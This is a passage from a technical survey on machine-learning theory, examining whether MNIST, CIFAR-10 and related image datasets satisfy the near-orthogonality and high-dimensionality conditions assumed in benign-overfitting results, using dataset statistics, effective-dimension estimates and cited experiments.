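Standard image datasets fall far short of the conditions on $d$. *Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* (2020) gives the sizes of two of these datasets, and *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) reports average overlaps in random batches of 512 images.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images $n$ | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Pixel values $d$ | 784 | 3,072 |
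| $n/d$ | 77 | 16 |
| $n^2/d$ | 4.6 million | 810,000 |
| Largest $n$ with $n^2\le d$ | 28 | 55 |
| Average overlap | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Even if images were as orthogonal as random points on a sphere, $d\ge n^2$ would allow only 55 training images from CIFAR-10. The limit would drop to two images with the constants in the proof by Kornowski and colleagues and a failure probability of 1%. The weaker condition $d\ge n$ also fails for both datasets in the last two rows of the table.

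The images are far from orthogonal, since their average overlap of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of 36°. The average is also 0.81 for CIFAR-100, and it is 0.58 for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (2025) reports overlaps of about 0.9 between generated images and training images that look different, for CIFAR-10 and for the face collection CelebA. The paper removes the leading principal directions before comparing details.

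As in the earlier model of pixel brightness, much of this overlap comes from the mean. Subtracting the mean brings the average inner product close to zero, because the centred vectors sum to zero. The typical size of an overlap then matters, and this depends on the effective dimension. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes 1,000 centred MNIST images as highly ill-conditioned, meaning that their variance is far larger in some directions than in others. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) finds that MNIST and CIFAR-10 both lie close to linear subspaces of much lower dimension.

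Within a single class the dimension is smaller still. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) puts it on the order of 10 for both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. An effective dimension of 10 would give a typical overlap of about 0.32. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* found a related effect in MNIST, where the Gram matrix of a batch of 512 images has a numerical rank of about 318. A linear model therefore cannot reliably fit arbitrary labels on those 512 images, even though each has 784 pixels.

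Learned features could in principle be more orthogonal than pixels. *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction* (2024) trained deep networks on samples from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an objective designed to spread the classes apart. Features of images from different classes were nearly orthogonal, but features from the same class were highly correlated. This structure helps to tell classes apart but makes it harder to isolate one wrong label. If all overlaps within a class were 0.9, only about a tenth of each feature vector's squared length would be left to distinguish an image from the rest of its class.

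Wang and Zhu's condition is more flexible, but raw images also fail it unless $\ell$ is very large. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and an average overlap of 0.81, we would need to raise the overlap to at least the 44th power to bring $n$ times the typical entry below 0.1. Wang and Zhu ran a simulation on 1,000 normalised CIFAR-10 images, using 800 randomly chosen pixel values from each. As the network became wider, its errors approached those of kernel regression at the predicted rate. The simulation tests the effect of width, not orthogonality, and they leave open which real datasets meet their condition.

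Frei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which compared two sizes of initial weights, also falls outside the theory. They note that the dataset is not high-dimensional in the required sense. They also used ordinary ReLU neurons with biases, whereas their theorems cover leaky neurons without biases. With the smaller initial weights, the stable rank still dropped quickly, much as the theorem for nearly orthogonal data predicts, and it rose above 10 only when the gap between training and test accuracy began to grow. With standard initial weights, it fell only late in training.

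The experiment shows that small initial weights can produce low-rank networks without nearly orthogonal data, so a low rank is not evidence that the theory applies. It also provides little evidence about benign overfitting, because it did not measure how much harm wrong labels cause. The tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 is more direct evidence.
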